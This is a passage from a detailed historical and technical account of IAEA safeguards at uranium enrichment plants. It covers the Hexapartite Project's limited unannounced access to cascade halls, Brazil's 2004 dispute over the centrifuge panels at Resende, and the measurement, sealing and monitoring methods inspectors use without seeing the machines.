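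### The terms of limited access

On 4 February 1983 the project concluded that inspectors should enter the cascade halls, but only a limited number of times a year and at short notice. This arrangement was known as limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA). Menzel, drawing on the project's own text, called it the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in states that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The negotiators were judging their own work, before anyone had tried the arrangement.

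*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) sets out the main terms. Inspectors could ask to enter a cascade hall during an announced routine inspection, or arrive at the plant at random without notice. In either case the operator had to let them in within two hours.

For plants with a capacity of up to about 1 million SWU a year, ten times that of the small plant in the worked example, the project expected inspectors to enter the halls between 4 and 12 times a year. They would also make 12 to 15 visits a year for work outside the halls, where they would examine records, measure uranium, and use seals and cameras. They would be able to verify feed before it entered the process, and product and tails before they left the plant.

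Inside the hall, inspectors mainly looked for signs of HEU. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a 1987 conference paper, describes the measurement the project chose, a "go/no-go" test that shows only whether the product gas is enriched to below 20 percent. Inspectors do not need the exact enrichment to rule out HEU, and exact figures from different points in a cascade could help someone work out how well the machines perform.

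An IAEA booklet on safeguards, written soon after the project ended, classes the arrangement for the cascade hall as verification at "special strategic points", so inspectors would not wander freely. Each plant's facility attachment was to specify the route to those points and what staff could cover before a visit. The American study predicted that any plan to bring inspectors inside would require changes to equipment to protect the technology. One option it discussed was a long, high wall to block the view of the cascades from the utility bays.

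The two-hour delay gave staff time to arrange an escort and to close or cover a machine that was open for repair, but a dishonest operator could also use it to remove evidence. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations to show whether anyone had disconnected an undeclared cylinder while the inspectors waited. Undoing changes to the pipes of a whole cascade would probably take longer than two hours, so the delay was less of a problem for detecting HEU.

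How often inspectors come matters too. If they make r visits at random times, and the cheating goes on for T days out of a possible T0, the chance that at least one visit falls on a day of cheating is:

P = 1 − (1 − T / T0)^r

Boyer and colleagues use this formula for undeclared LEU, but it applies equally well to HEU. If the owner of the small plant in the worked example used the whole plant to make HEU, producing one significant quantity would take a twentieth of the year, or about 18 days. Twelve random visits a year would give inspectors a 46 percent chance of arriving during those days (1 − 0.95^12), and four visits would give them a 19 percent chance.

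These figures leave out the time the owner would need to prepare the cascades and restore them, and the traces inspectors might notice afterwards, so the real chance of detection could be much higher. A larger plant, however, could finish the job sooner. The IAEA aimed to detect HEU within a month with "high confidence", and on this arithmetic a handful of random visits could not achieve that by timing alone. Much depended on what inspectors could see and measure inside, and on how far the risk of a surprise visit deterred an owner from trying.

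By 2006 the IAEA was making 6 to 10 such visits a year to existing centrifuge plants, on top of its scheduled inspections. That was within the range the project had expected two decades earlier.

### What each side gave up

The owners gave up their strongest protection, which was keeping inspectors out of the halls. They also lost control over the timing of visits. An operator with a month's notice can prepare the hall at leisure, but under LFUA, every hall had to be ready for inspection, and every secret in it quick to cover, on any working day.

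The inspectorates accepted much less than free access. They could not stay in the halls continuously, and under the lowest agreed frequency they might enter only once every three months, although they were supposed to detect HEU within a month. They also accepted a yes-or-no test for the most important measurement. LFUA seems closest to the American option in which inspectors walk the floor with portable detectors, but the Americans had estimated that this option would require weekly to monthly visits, and the project made monthly visits the upper end of its range.

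Both sides could defend the agreement to their own people. An inspectorate that had been turned away at Almelo could now send someone inside at two hours' notice. An owner could tell its engineers that visitors would be few, that they would be there to look for HEU, and that competitors had accepted the same terms.

The competitors' acceptance mattered a great deal, because a company that admitted inspectors when its rivals did not would have taken on a disadvantage and a risk that they avoided. According to the conference paper on gamma techniques, the approach was to apply equally to all technology holders. Within Urenco, equal terms also removed the danger that one partner's concession would expose the secrets of the other two. They also countered the old suspicion that the United States wanted to burden other countries' enrichment industries, because the United States would apply the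 same approach to its own centrifuge plants.

As nuclear-weapon states, the United States and Britain did not have to do this, but both made a diplomatic commitment to the approach. The equality was still incomplete. In the United States, as Durst and colleagues explain, the IAEA selects plants for inspection from a list of eligible sites, so an American plant might be on the list without being inspected. The Dutch and West German governments had no such list. Through the project, they gained a promise that any centrifuge plant under inspection, in any of the six countries, would face the same basic terms.

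Governments then had to turn those terms into facility attachments, one plant at a time, which was slow. When the IAEA wrote its booklet, its inspectors had not yet worked inside a cascade hall, and it described LFUA as under negotiation. The former official in the PNNL interviews, who took over putting the agreement into practice, remembers still negotiating in 1985. The United States and the IAEA discussed an attachment for Portsmouth in the same years, when the trust the delegations had built during the project was still fragile.

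## What happened at Resende in 2004?

Brazil took no part in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. While the six governments were negotiating, the Brazilian navy was secretly developing a centrifuge, outside international safeguards, to make fuel for a nuclear submarine. By 2004 Brazil was preparing to run the navy's centrifuges in a commercial plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro, and had put panels in front of them. The IAEA wanted to see behind the panels, and the two sides argued about it for most of the year.

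### The screens at Aramar

Othon Pinheiro da Silva, the naval officer who led the work, had studied nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Morrison's paper, *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, dates Pinheiro da Silva's first centrifuge to 1981, when he and his team were developing the technology. In 1987 Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium, and the next year it opened a pilot plant at Aramar, a navy research centre in the state of São Paulo. The wider secret programme also included work on nuclear explosives. In 1990 President Fernando Collor de Mello revealed a test shaft at an air force base and ceremonially shovelled dirt into it. Brazil then accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but foreigners remembered the programme when they heard about the panels at Resende.

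The navy's centrifuges at Aramar already stood behind screens. In Patti's *O Programa Nuclear Brasileiro* (2014), a collection of interviews, Othon says that he ordered the screens and negotiated with Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA. He thought Brazil was entitled to protect its technology and the IAEA to check that no enriched uranium went missing. A screen could satisfy both if it hid the machines but let inspectors see that there was no secret pipe. Othon left active service in 1994, so the idea was at least ten years old when the dispute began.

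Othon also published an essay on the inspections in 2004. Renata Dalaqua, who has studied the role of centrifuges in Brazilian nuclear policy, gives its title, which translates as "The nuclear inspections in Brazil and the French public urinal". He was presumably referring to the old Paris street urinal, whose screen hid a man's middle but left his head and feet visible.

Even Brazil's critics accepted that the precedent existed. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, a 2004 article in *Science*, Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin wrote that the IAEA had "unfortunately" let the navy shield its pilot centrifuges for several years. They objected that Resende would be much larger. Measurements at any enrichment plant leave some uranium unaccounted for, and at a large plant that amount could be big enough to matter.

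On 11 July 2000, the state nuclear fuel company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), signed a contract with the navy for the Resende plant. The navy would design and install the centrifuges, and INB would operate the plant. Palmer and Milhollin put the capacity of the first cascade at 20,000 SWU a year. They expected the plant to reach 100,000 SWU by 2010, the size of the small plant in the worked example, and 200,000 by 2014.

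They also calculated that the first cascade could produce enough HEU for five or six bombs a year, at about 3,500 SWU per bomb. Boyer's rule of thumb of 5,000 SWU for a significant quantity would give four. Brazil angrily rejected the estimate. But the estimate was of what the machines could do if reconfigured, and Palmer and Milhollin saw little evidence that Brazil intended to build weapons.

### The refusals of early 2004

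According to the *Annual Report 2004* (2004) of ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine agency, Brazil first agreed on an inspection approach with ABACC in September 2003, and ABACC then aimed to restart negotiations with the IAEA in 2004. IAEA inspectors visited the unfinished plant in February and March 2004, before those talks had resumed, and could not see the centrifuges.

The dispute became public on 4 April, when *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* (Slevin, 2004), on the front page of the Washington Post, reported that Brazil had refused to let inspectors examine the plant. Other news organisations repeated this the same day, including the wire agency UPI in *Brazil keeping nuclear inspectors at bay* (2004).

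That made the refusal sound more complete than it was. Further down, Slevin reported that inspectors had been inside the plant and found new walls and coverings over the equipment. Brazil's science ministry confirmed the February and March visits in a statement carried by the state news agency, Agência Brasil, and said it had kept only the centrifuges from the inspectors. Palmer and Milhollin still wrote in October that Brazil had barred the plant's doors.

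Sources also disagree about when the dispute started. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* dates it to April, when inspectors arrived and had to stay in the vicinity of the plant. The earlier dates are more reliable because the Brazilian government confirmed them while trying to play the matter down. April is probably when the public found out.

On 5 April the foreign ministry issued a note, which Agência Brasil (2004) printed in full. The ministry said Brazil wanted inspection rules that gave the agencies effective control of the uranium and let Brazil protect its technological secrets and commercial interests. It said the plant would enrich uranium to only 5 percent and that ABACC had already accepted the procedures Brazil was proposing.

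This was a useful argument for Brazil, since it meant that one of the two inspectorates was satisfied. But it deserves limited weight, because Brazil and Argentina run ABACC themselves. One of the four members of its governing commission was Odair Dias Gonçalves, who was also defending the panels in public as president of Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission. Still, ABACC did more than approve what Brazil wanted. Its commission had asked a group of specialists in sensitive plants to review the approach. They met in February and recommended additional measures, which the commission approved in April and Brazil accepted as an annex to the 2003 document.

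### From the September proposal to the November announcement

Talks with the IAEA restarted in Vienna in September 2004, when Brazil presented a new proposal. The panels around the centrifuges were about 2 metres high, according to NotiSur's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004), which cites an unnamed Brazilian official. Brazil offered to lower them slightly so that inspectors could see the pipes leading to and from the machines, but not the machines. ABACC, which also attended, recorded that the proposed procedure was meant to help particularly with unannounced inspections, and that the parties discussed how to verify the design of the first cascade without seeing its centrifuges.

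On 18 October Gonçalves told reporters in Rio that the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access", and that he was very optimistic it would accept the proposal. Three IAEA inspectors came to Resende the next day. They reportedly saw pipes and valves, while panels still covered the rest of the centrifuges. Diplomats had expected Brazil and the IAEA to sign an agreement around this time, but the two sides did not sign one.

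Brazil and the IAEA described the October visit differently. Brazilian officials said that the IAEA had become "more flexible", and NotiSur concluded that the agency had backed down. Melissa Fleming, the IAEA's spokeswoman, replied that the agency would not compromise on the technical requirements for ensuring that nobody diverted nuclear material.

Inspectors returned from 16 to 18 November to check the plant's design, and this seems to have been the decisive visit. ABACC, which took part, reports that the inspectors tested and approved a method based on photographs. They used it to complete a satisfactory initial verification of the first cascade's design without looking at the centrifuges.

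On 24 November the science minister, Eduardo Campos, announced a little prematurely that the plant would start up before the end of the year because the IAEA had verified its design. But Fleming told reporters that the agency was still completing its assessment of how to inspect the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. A European diplomat thought a deal might be a week away.

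The next day the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, spoke of "an agreement in principle". The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* treats this as the IAEA's acceptance of Brazil's proposal and the end of the dispute. But according to an American embassy cable, published as Scoop's *Brazil and the Iaea*, the Brazilian diplomat responsible for the subject, Santiago Mourão, said that although the press reports sounded correct, Brazil had not yet received a formal reply as far as he knew.

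The IAEA accepted the panels in November 2004, but only for the plant's testing phase, and the final inspection rules came later. ABACC's secretariat was still reporting to its commission on the negotiations in December, and in June 2005 Gonçalves said that the agreement covered only testing.

### What the two sides agreed

The terms are confidential, so what outsiders know comes from officials' remarks and the trade press:

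| Subject | Reported term | How firm the report is |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes and valves | Inspectors can see them | Brazil announced this before the October visit, and several accounts agree |
| Centrifuges | They stay behind panels | Both sides' statements fit this |
| Panels | Brazil makes them smaller | Morrison, from a single source |
| Places where uranium enters and leaves the cascades | Extra containment and surveillance | Squassoni and Fite, repeated by Morrison |
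| Later modules | Brazil redesigns the casings | Squassoni and Fite, from a single trade report |

Squassoni and Fite wrote that a compromise "apparently" allowed Brazil to cover the bearings in the first module, which has four cascades, but required it to redesign the casings for later modules. A centrifuge's rotor spins inside a closed casing, so a casing that also concealed the bearings would presumably make the panels unnecessary. If the requirement for later modules is reported accurately, the deal gave Brazil only a temporary exception for the panels.

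Squassoni and Fite took this from an article dated 8 November in the newsletter Nuclear Fuel. That was a week before the decisive visit and more than two weeks before ElBaradei spoke, so the parties could have changed the term afterwards. Neither ElBaradei nor the Brazilian ministers mentioned it in their reported remarks, although Brazil had an obvious reason to keep quiet about such a concession.

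Even without that term, both sides compromised. The IAEA gave up its request to see the centrifuges, which was a real concession. Brazil gave up panels that had hidden the pipes along with the centrifuges, and it accepted more surveillance where the uranium goes in and out. The outcome matched the agency's legal position, which was stronger on the pipes than on the centrifuges.

### Brazil's case for the panels

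Brazil's main argument was that it had a valuable invention to protect. Gonçalves described the invention to Braun (2005), in *Brazil's Enrichment To Go On*. Designers try to keep a centrifuge's spinning rotor from touching its supports, because contact causes friction and wear. He said most of them use a magnet to do this at one end of the rotor. The Brazilian design did it at both ends, so the whole rotor floated, and he believed no other country had achieved this.

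The invention's value is hard to judge. Squassoni and Fite cite critics who said that Urenco had tried the same approach and dropped it because it was inefficient. Brazil claimed that its process was 25 or 30 percent more efficient than others, but reports of the claim varied. NotiSur reported that Brazil was comparing it with American enrichment plants. The United States was then still using gaseous diffusion, which needs far more electricity than centrifuges, so a centrifuge only 30 percent more efficient than those plants would be very poor. If Brazil meant that its centrifuges were 30 percent more efficient than Urenco's, that would have been remarkable, but no outsider could check the claim while the machines were secret.

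The immediate commercial stakes were also modest. Brazil expected to save $10 million to $12 million a year by enriching its own fuel. At that rate, it would take 15 to 18 years to recover the plant's reported cost of $180 million, excluding operating costs. Brazil did not plan to export enriched uranium until about 2015, though those later sales could still have made the secret worth protecting. Brazilian officials also valued the technology for other reasons. José Dirceu, the president's chief of staff until 2005, called it "strategic intellectual property".

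The argument about time was stronger. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil did not think it could cover its machines in the two hours the Hexapartite terms allowed before a visit. This is plausible if the sensitive part was visible on every machine, since staff would have had to cover a whole hall of centrifuges each time. Permanent panels would solve the problem and let inspectors enter sooner. The argument is less convincing as a reason to hide the pipes, which Brazil later agreed to show.

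Brazil also felt it was being treated unequally. Gonçalves said that Brazil had built Resende the same way as Aramar, including the panels, and that the IAEA had changed its mind only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In February 2004, the month of the first refusal, President George W. Bush proposed barring countries without working enrichment plants from acquiring them. A Brazilian diplomat told Slevin that the IAEA's insistence on seeing the machines was politically motivated and that Brazil disliked treaties that were "discriminatory in their intent".

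Brazil had a fair complaint, because the IAEA had accepted the navy's screens at Aramar and the navy had then designed a larger plant on the assumption that the agency would accept them again. But accepting screens at a small pilot plant did not oblige the IAEA to accept them at a commercial one. The agency can ask for more information when a plant's size makes cheating easier or its consequences worse. Brazil had also put up the panels at Resende before agreeing with the IAEA on how to inspect the plant.

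### The IAEA's case for looking behind them

Fleming said that inspectors needed to see the centrifuges to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert nuclear technology from the plant. The Arms Control Association noted that the IAEA asked for similar access elsewhere. The Hexapartite terms let staff cover particular items before a visit, but Brazil wanted to cover every machine all the time.

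The agency also had to confirm that the plant matched its declared design. Brazil offered to let inspectors test all the uranium entering and leaving the plant, as well as the plant's surroundings. Palmer and Milhollin pointed out that these tests would not rule out a hidden supply of uranium connected behind the panels. If the IAEA could not see the pipes, it would have had to take Brazil's word that there was no such connection.

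So the IAEA had a strong case against the panels as they stood in February. Its case weakened after September, when Brazil offered to show the pipes, because the agency then had to explain what else it would learn by looking at the machines.

Diplomats and nuclear experts told Slevin that the IAEA also wanted to know where Brazil's programme had come from and who had supplied it, as part of its investigation of the black market run by Abdul Qadeer Khan. Seeing the centrifuges could have helped, because an inspector might have recognised a rotor or a bearing. The investigation was important, but it is doubtful that a centrifuge's origin was part of the minimum information the IAEA could demand under Brazil's safeguards agreement. If these sources were right, Brazil had some reason to suspect that the inspectors wanted more than assurance about the uranium.

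### Did the panels hide a Urenco design?

Palmer and Milhollin doubted that Brazil was really worried about the IAEA leaking its secrets. They suspected that it was hiding where the centrifuges came from. Their main evidence was the case of Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of MAN Technologie, a German company that had developed centrifuges for Urenco. Brazil arrested him in December 1996, and Germany wanted him extradited for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. Palmer and Milhollin wrote that there was evidence he and other experts had also helped Brazil, citing a 1998 report in Nuclear Fuel. If he had, inspectors who saw the machines might recognise Urenco's work.

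NotiSur adds that the Brazilian navy had admitted that Schaab worked on "ultrasecret" projects for the military. This is probably the most damaging detail, because it comes from the navy, which built the centrifuges. But NotiSur does not say when he did the work or whether it involved centrifuges.

Schaab is unlikely to have been the original source, because Othon's team had a working centrifuge in 1981, fifteen years before his arrest, and Brazil had announced its success by 1987. He could still have helped improve later models, such as the machines at Resende. David Albright, a physicist and former nuclear inspector, alleged separately that Germans had helped Brazil develop an earlier centrifuge.

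Othon denied copying the machine. In the interview he said he was inspired by an American project he heard about at a seminar at MIT. He said the idea for the suspension came from a speaker who mentioned a system developed for NASA, which Othon then read about in a magazine. This is his own recollection, and he was defending his life's work, but the account is specific and gives a possible origin for the magnetic bearings that does not involve Urenco.

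His account also undercuts Campos's claim that the technology was "100 percent Brazilian", and so does other evidence of foreign help. Brazil had acquired German centrifuges in the 1950s, though they were obsolete by the time the navy began its work. Morrison cites a researcher who found that Brazil delayed announcing its success in 1987 so that it could secretly import key machinery, including a special West German lathe for making centrifuges. Brazil also employed technicians who had trained in Germany. So there is good evidence that Brazil had foreign help with tools and training, but much less that it copied a complete Urenco machine.

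Even the critics' remark about the bearings can support either view. If Urenco had tried magnetic bearings at both ends and rejected them, then Brazil's machine differed from the ones Urenco was using. But Urenco would also have researched the idea, and someone with access to that research could have passed it on.

There was less evidence for the rumours about Pakistan, and it was weak. Henry Sokolski, who ran a non-proliferation research centre in Washington, reportedly told a Brazilian newspaper in September 2004 that unnamed IAEA officials were speculating about technology from Khan's network. A Brazilian scientist called the idea absurd.

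The panels don't show whether Brazil was protecting its own invention or hiding a stolen one, because it would have wanted them in either case. Othon had ordered screens at Aramar by 1994, before Schaab's arrest caused a scandal, so they cannot have been a response to it. Urenco's governments, which had no stolen design to hide, also wanted to restrict what inspectors could see. And Brazil had a domestic reason to conceal even legal foreign help, since some observers thought it had exaggerated how Brazilian the programme was to win public support.

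Schaab may well have given the Brazilian military some help with centrifuges. The panels may have been there to hide Urenco's designs, but this is unproven, and the November agreement meant that the IAEA would not find out by looking. The suspicion concerned a past theft of technology, so even if it were true, it would not show that Brazil intended to divert uranium.

### Washington's position and the comparison with Iran

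American officials praised Brazil instead of objecting loudly to the panels, even though Bush had said in his speech proposing limits on enrichment that the IAEA must have all the tools it needed. Roger Noriega, the assistant secretary of state, said that the United States had confidence in Brazil and that the IAEA was the right body to handle the matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. The strongest public warning came from John Bolton, the under-secretary for arms control, who urged Brazil to settle the dispute so that it would not "cast a pall" over the 2005 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a Brazilian diplomat, Sérgio Duarte, was to chair.

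Secretary of State Colin Powell visited Brazil in early October, two weeks before the inspectors. He said that Brazil had no interest in nuclear weapons and called the dispute "a matter between Brazil and the IAEA". Agência Brasil's *Amorim* (2004) reports that Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said at a joint press conference that his country had nothing to hide. He also said that Brazil would delay signing the Additional Protocol because it did not want to reveal its technology at that moment.

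The Americans seem to have been firmer in private. The Los Angeles Times reported that Washington had pressed Brazil to give inspectors full access, out of concern that Iran might copy Brazil's refusal. In April, officials had told Slevin that American envoys would push for better cooperation with the IAEA. This fits the public praise if the United States wanted Brazil to compromise but did not want an open quarrel with a friendly democracy that it did not suspect of building a bomb. COHA's *For Nuclear Brazil, It's Good to Have Friends in High Places* mentions a less flattering but speculative theory, that Powell was repaying Brazil for its help in Haiti.

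Wolfsthal and Williams (2004) argued in *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation* that the policy was a mistake. They wrote that few people seriously believed Brazil was seeking a bomb, but that Washington's passivity undercut the IAEA just as the agency was trying to get answers from Iran. They objected to treating enrichment as a concern only when hostile governments did it. James Goodby, a former American nuclear negotiator, had similarly told Slevin in April that the same rules had to apply to friends and adversaries.

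Brazil found the comparison with Iran insulting. Gonçalves pointed out that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work, and that inspectors had found highly enriched uranium where it should not have been. Brazil had declared Resende and was negotiating over how to inspect it. The US State Department's spokesman also said that nobody should confuse the two cases, and Powell did not expect the final arrangement to give Iran or North Korea more bargaining power.

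This is a good answer to the charge that Brazil was behaving like Iran, but only a partial answer to the worry about precedent. Palmer and Milhollin argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers no legal ground for treating the two countries differently, so Iran could demand whatever Brazil received. They were right about the treaty but overlooked the safeguards agreements made under it. Brazil's four-party agreement gives technological secrets more weight than the standard text that applies to Iran. The IAEA could also reasonably ask for more from a state that had hidden its enrichment programme for 18 years. Iran could still ask why inspectors needed to see its centrifuges if they could do their work at Resende without seeing Brazil's. To answer, the IAEA would have to cite Iran's record as well as the technical needs of inspection.

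## How do inspectors check a plant whose machines they cannot see?

IAEA inspectors can check an enrichment plant without understanding how its centrifuges work. In their guide for plant designers, Durst and colleagues wrote that the agency "DOES NOT NEED" to verify the inner workings of the rotors, bearings and housings. Inspectors need to know how much uranium passes through the machines and how far the machines enrich it. They can learn most of this at the boundary of the secret area by measuring what crosses it: cylinders on carts, gas in pipes, tiny particles that leak out, and some radiation that passes through a panel.

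### Weighing and sampling the cylinders

Inspectors pick cylinders at random and compare their weight and enrichment with the plant's records. They check the weight with their own portable balance or test the operator's scale with a known weight. According to Boyer, they can weigh a cylinder to within about 1 to 5 kilograms. Durst and colleagues give the portable balance's accuracy as 1 to 5 percent of the total weight, or at least 140 kilograms on a 14-tonne cylinder. Kilograms are probably the right unit, because the plant's own scales are normally accurate to about 0.01 percent and a balance with errors of 1 percent or more would be little use for checking them.

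To measure enrichment quickly, inspectors hold a detector against the cylinder and count the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off. The steel absorbs some of the rays, so they also measure the wall's thickness with ultrasound. The whole job takes about five minutes.

A gas sample takes an hour or more but is far more accurate. Boyer, Anheier and colleagues (2013), in *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches*, describe the procedure. Staff heat the cylinder until its contents are evenly mixed, then connect an empty bottle that the inspector has already weighed. They cool the bottle in liquid nitrogen, which draws in 4 to 8 grams of UF6. The inspector watches throughout, weighs the bottle again and seals it for shipment to the IAEA's laboratory. The international targets for measurement error show what the extra trouble achieves:

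| Uranium in the cylinder | Portable detector, random error | Portable detector, systematic error | Laboratory sample, each type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Natural | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Depleted | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |

Random errors partly cancel out over many cylinders, but systematic errors do not. The small plant in the worked example ships 758 kilograms of uranium-235 a year in its product. A 2 percent systematic error on that amount is 15 kilograms, while a 0.1 percent error is less than 1 kilogram.

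Inspectors typically take only one to three gas samples at each monthly inspection, and the IAEA generally ships a year's samples together. Until then the bottles stay at the plant under seal, and Boyer and colleagues warn that one badly tied seal could invalidate the whole year's set. To make shipping easier, ABACC worked with the Argentine chemist Osvaldo Cristallini on a different way of collecting UF6, described in its *Development of the Method*. His method turns the sample into a stable solid, which is cheaper and safer to transport, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The results were confirmed at a Brazilian enrichment plant.

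Inspectors can do all this without learning how a centrifuge works. They can, however, calculate how much separative work the whole plant did from the weights and enrichments of the feed, product and tails. The owner can still keep the performance of each machine secret by preventing inspectors from counting the centrifuges.

The main weakness of random checks is that they cover only the cylinders the operator has declared. Even among those, the IAEA aims for only a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion of low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium.

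### The yearly inventory

Once a year inspectors compare all the uranium on the site with the plant's records. They check the cylinders, the waste and the traps that catch stray gas. Durst and colleagues estimate that this can take ten inspectors five working days. The plant can keep running during the inventory if temporary cameras cover the feed and withdrawal stations, so that inspectors would notice a swapped cylinder.

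Inspectors usually cannot measure the gas inside running centrifuges, but there is very little of it. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) assumes that a 50-SWU machine contains 10 grams of uranium and the pipes serving it another 10. If the small plant used such machines, it would have 2,000 of them, and together with their pipes they would hold 40 kilograms of uranium. Even if all of it were enriched to 4 percent, it would contain only 1.6 kilograms of uranium-235. Hiding the machines therefore adds little uncertainty to the inventory. Uranium that has stuck to the equipment over the years is harder to estimate, and inspectors may ask to measure it if too much uranium is unaccounted for.

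An inventory can show that uranium has gone missing, but sometimes as much as a year after the loss. Like any check of the plant's accounts, it also misses uranium that was fed into the centrifuges without being declared.

### Daily declarations and random visits

The IAEA added daily declarations largely because the Hexapartite approach did not deal adequately with undeclared feed. The agency had already used them at other plants, such as fuel factories. Every day, staff record the state of the plant in a tamper-resistant computer known as the mailbox. Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and compare the entries with the actual cylinders, so the operator has to commit to the figures before knowing whether anyone will check them.

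Random visits work only if the cylinders are still at the plant when inspectors arrive, so the operator agrees to hold arrivals and shipments for a set time. Suppose inspectors make six random visits a year, the most that Durst and colleagues mention. If the operator holds each cylinder for ten days, the chance that at least one visit falls within that time is about 15 percent (1 − (1 − 10/365)^6). Holding it for thirty days raises the chance to about 40 percent. Longer holding times let the same few inspectors check more of the flow, but the owner has to wait longer to use the feed or deliver the product.

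The mailbox contains information about cylinders and uranium, but nothing about rotors or bearings. A dishonest operator could leave a cylinder off the list, and inspectors would catch the omission only if they arrived while the cylinder was on the site and noticed that it wasn't listed. As another check, the IAEA has been developing *FACET*, a set of software tools that traces individual cylinders by serial number through the data countries have declared. An operator who used an undeclared cylinder would then have to explain any trace of it in another country's records.

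### Seals, cameras and photographs

Once inspectors have measured a cylinder, they put one seal on its valve cover and another on its drain plug. If both seals are intact at the next visit, the inspectors do not have to measure the cylinder again. This saves a lot of work on cylinders of tails, which can accumulate at a plant by the thousand. Sealing a cylinder reveals nothing about the centrifuges, but a seal shows only whether someone may have opened the cylinder. If a forklift driver breaks a seal by accident, inspectors have the same doubt about the contents as if a thief had broken it.

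Cameras are useful mainly at the feed and withdrawal stations, where they record which cylinders staff connect. Owners and governments generally do not allow cameras in the cascade halls, because one that showed the pipes would probably also show the machines.

Measuring at the boundary works only if inspectors know every place where uranium can cross it. So they have to check the pipes from time to time, and during LFUA visits they compare the hall with reference photographs. The photo albums stay at the plant under seal, as sensitive drawings do. Baker, Dekker and colleagues (1994) found in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* that the repetitive layout of Urenco's cascades helped, presumably because an added pipe would break the pattern.

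At newer plants, inspectors have also used a laser scanner that makes a three-dimensional image of the equipment. A scan can reveal small changes that a person with an album might miss, but Durst and colleagues warn that it also captures intricate design details. More accurate scans increase the risk to the owner, who therefore needs strict control over where the images go.

### Load cells at the stations

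Load cells are sensors that continuously weigh a cylinder as it empties or fills, so inspectors with access to the readings could follow the flow of uranium. Goldston and colleagues explain that load cells and enrichment monitors on the pipes would together let the IAEA calculate the balances of total uranium and uranium-235 for each group of cascades in near real time.

An inspector learns more about how the plant runs from continuous readings than from a monthly weighing. The readings would show, for instance, when a group of cascades slowed or stopped. They would not reveal how a centrifuge achieves its output, but an owner might still reasonably want to limit how much detail leaves the site. Durst and colleagues similarly advise designers to cover instrument displays that show operating conditions the owner has not agreed to share.

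The more serious problem for inspectors is that the operator owns the load cells and could supply false readings. In 2016 the technical requirements for sharing the data reliably were still under development. Goldston and colleagues proposed measuring the flow in the pipes instead, with instruments under IAEA seal. The simplest design would require a restriction inside the pipe. Designs without one would be much more complicated.

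### CEMO and its false alarms

The Continuous Enrichment Monitor, or CEMO, was an early attempt to check for HEU without sending anyone into the hall. Britain developed it for the IAEA. Engineers installed a prototype at Capenhurst in 1989 and, in July 1992, a version that monitored eight cascades with one detector each.

Each detector sat on the pipe that carried the product out of the cascade hall. It counted the gamma rays from uranium-235 to find how much of that isotope was in the pipe. A small radioactive source also sent X-rays through the pipe, and since the gas absorbed some of them, the number that got through gave the gas pressure. Baker and colleagues give the calculation as:

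E = K × γ / p

where E is the enrichment, γ is the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe, p is the pressure and K is a constant found by calibration. If the pressure stayed the same and the uranium-235 signal doubled, the enrichment had doubled.

Inspectors mainly needed to know whether the monitor could confirm that the product was LEU. Because the detectors were outside the area reserved for LFUA visits, inspectors could service them without seeing a centrifuge. The monitor also showed the pressure in the pipe and when a cascade stopped, which gave inspectors some information about the cascade's reliability. Urenco did not seem to mind, since it wrote that it would welcome the device.

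UF6 leaves uranium deposits inside the pipe, and the uranium-235 in them gives off the same gamma rays as the uranium-235 in the gas. On one of the eight Capenhurst cascades, the signal from the deposits was more than twice the signal from the gas, and the monitor had to be recalibrated.

Urenco worried about false alarms. Baker and colleagues wrote that if the monitor wrongly failed to confirm LEU, operators and inspectors would have to spend a lot of effort finding out why, and people would doubt an innocent plant. They did not expect this to happen, based on the trials. But Boyer and colleagues report that CEMO later gave a few false alarms and that Urenco came to have more confidence in wipe samples, citing a 2012 conversation with Peter Friend, who had co-written Urenco's optimistic paper. Boyer and colleagues do not explain what caused the alarms, though the deposits are an obvious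 possible cause.

### OLEM

The IAEA's newer On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) also counts gamma rays from uranium-235, but it uses pressure and temperature sensors to work out how much gas is in the pipe. It therefore doesn't need a radioactive source like CEMO's, which had to be replaced every two or three years. The design drew on experience with CEMO and with a portable instrument that inspectors had used in the halls (Ely 2014, *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*). Los Alamos and Urenco had also tested an intermediate design. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* reports that this monitor's error was normally below 1 percent of the measured enrichment, although some readings jumped.

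The IAEA first used OLEM in January 2016 at Natanz in Iran. Iran had promised in a nuclear agreement the year before not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 percent. Testing samples from Natanz had taken three weeks or longer, mostly because they had to travel to Austria, while the monitor could measure enrichment around the clock. Its components sit in sealed boxes coated with paint that shows tampering, and its computer encrypts the data it sends.

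OLEM is designed for pipes outside the cascade hall that combine the gas from several cascades. Goldston and colleagues calculate that a plant of 4 million SWU a year, with eight groups of ten cascades, would need 24 monitors, one each for the feed, product and tails of every group. Monitoring groups is cheaper than monitoring every cascade and reveals less about any one of them. But someone could remove gas between a cascade and the monitor. Baker and colleagues had already advised that a monitor on a shared pipe would need seals or cameras covering the places where this could happen.

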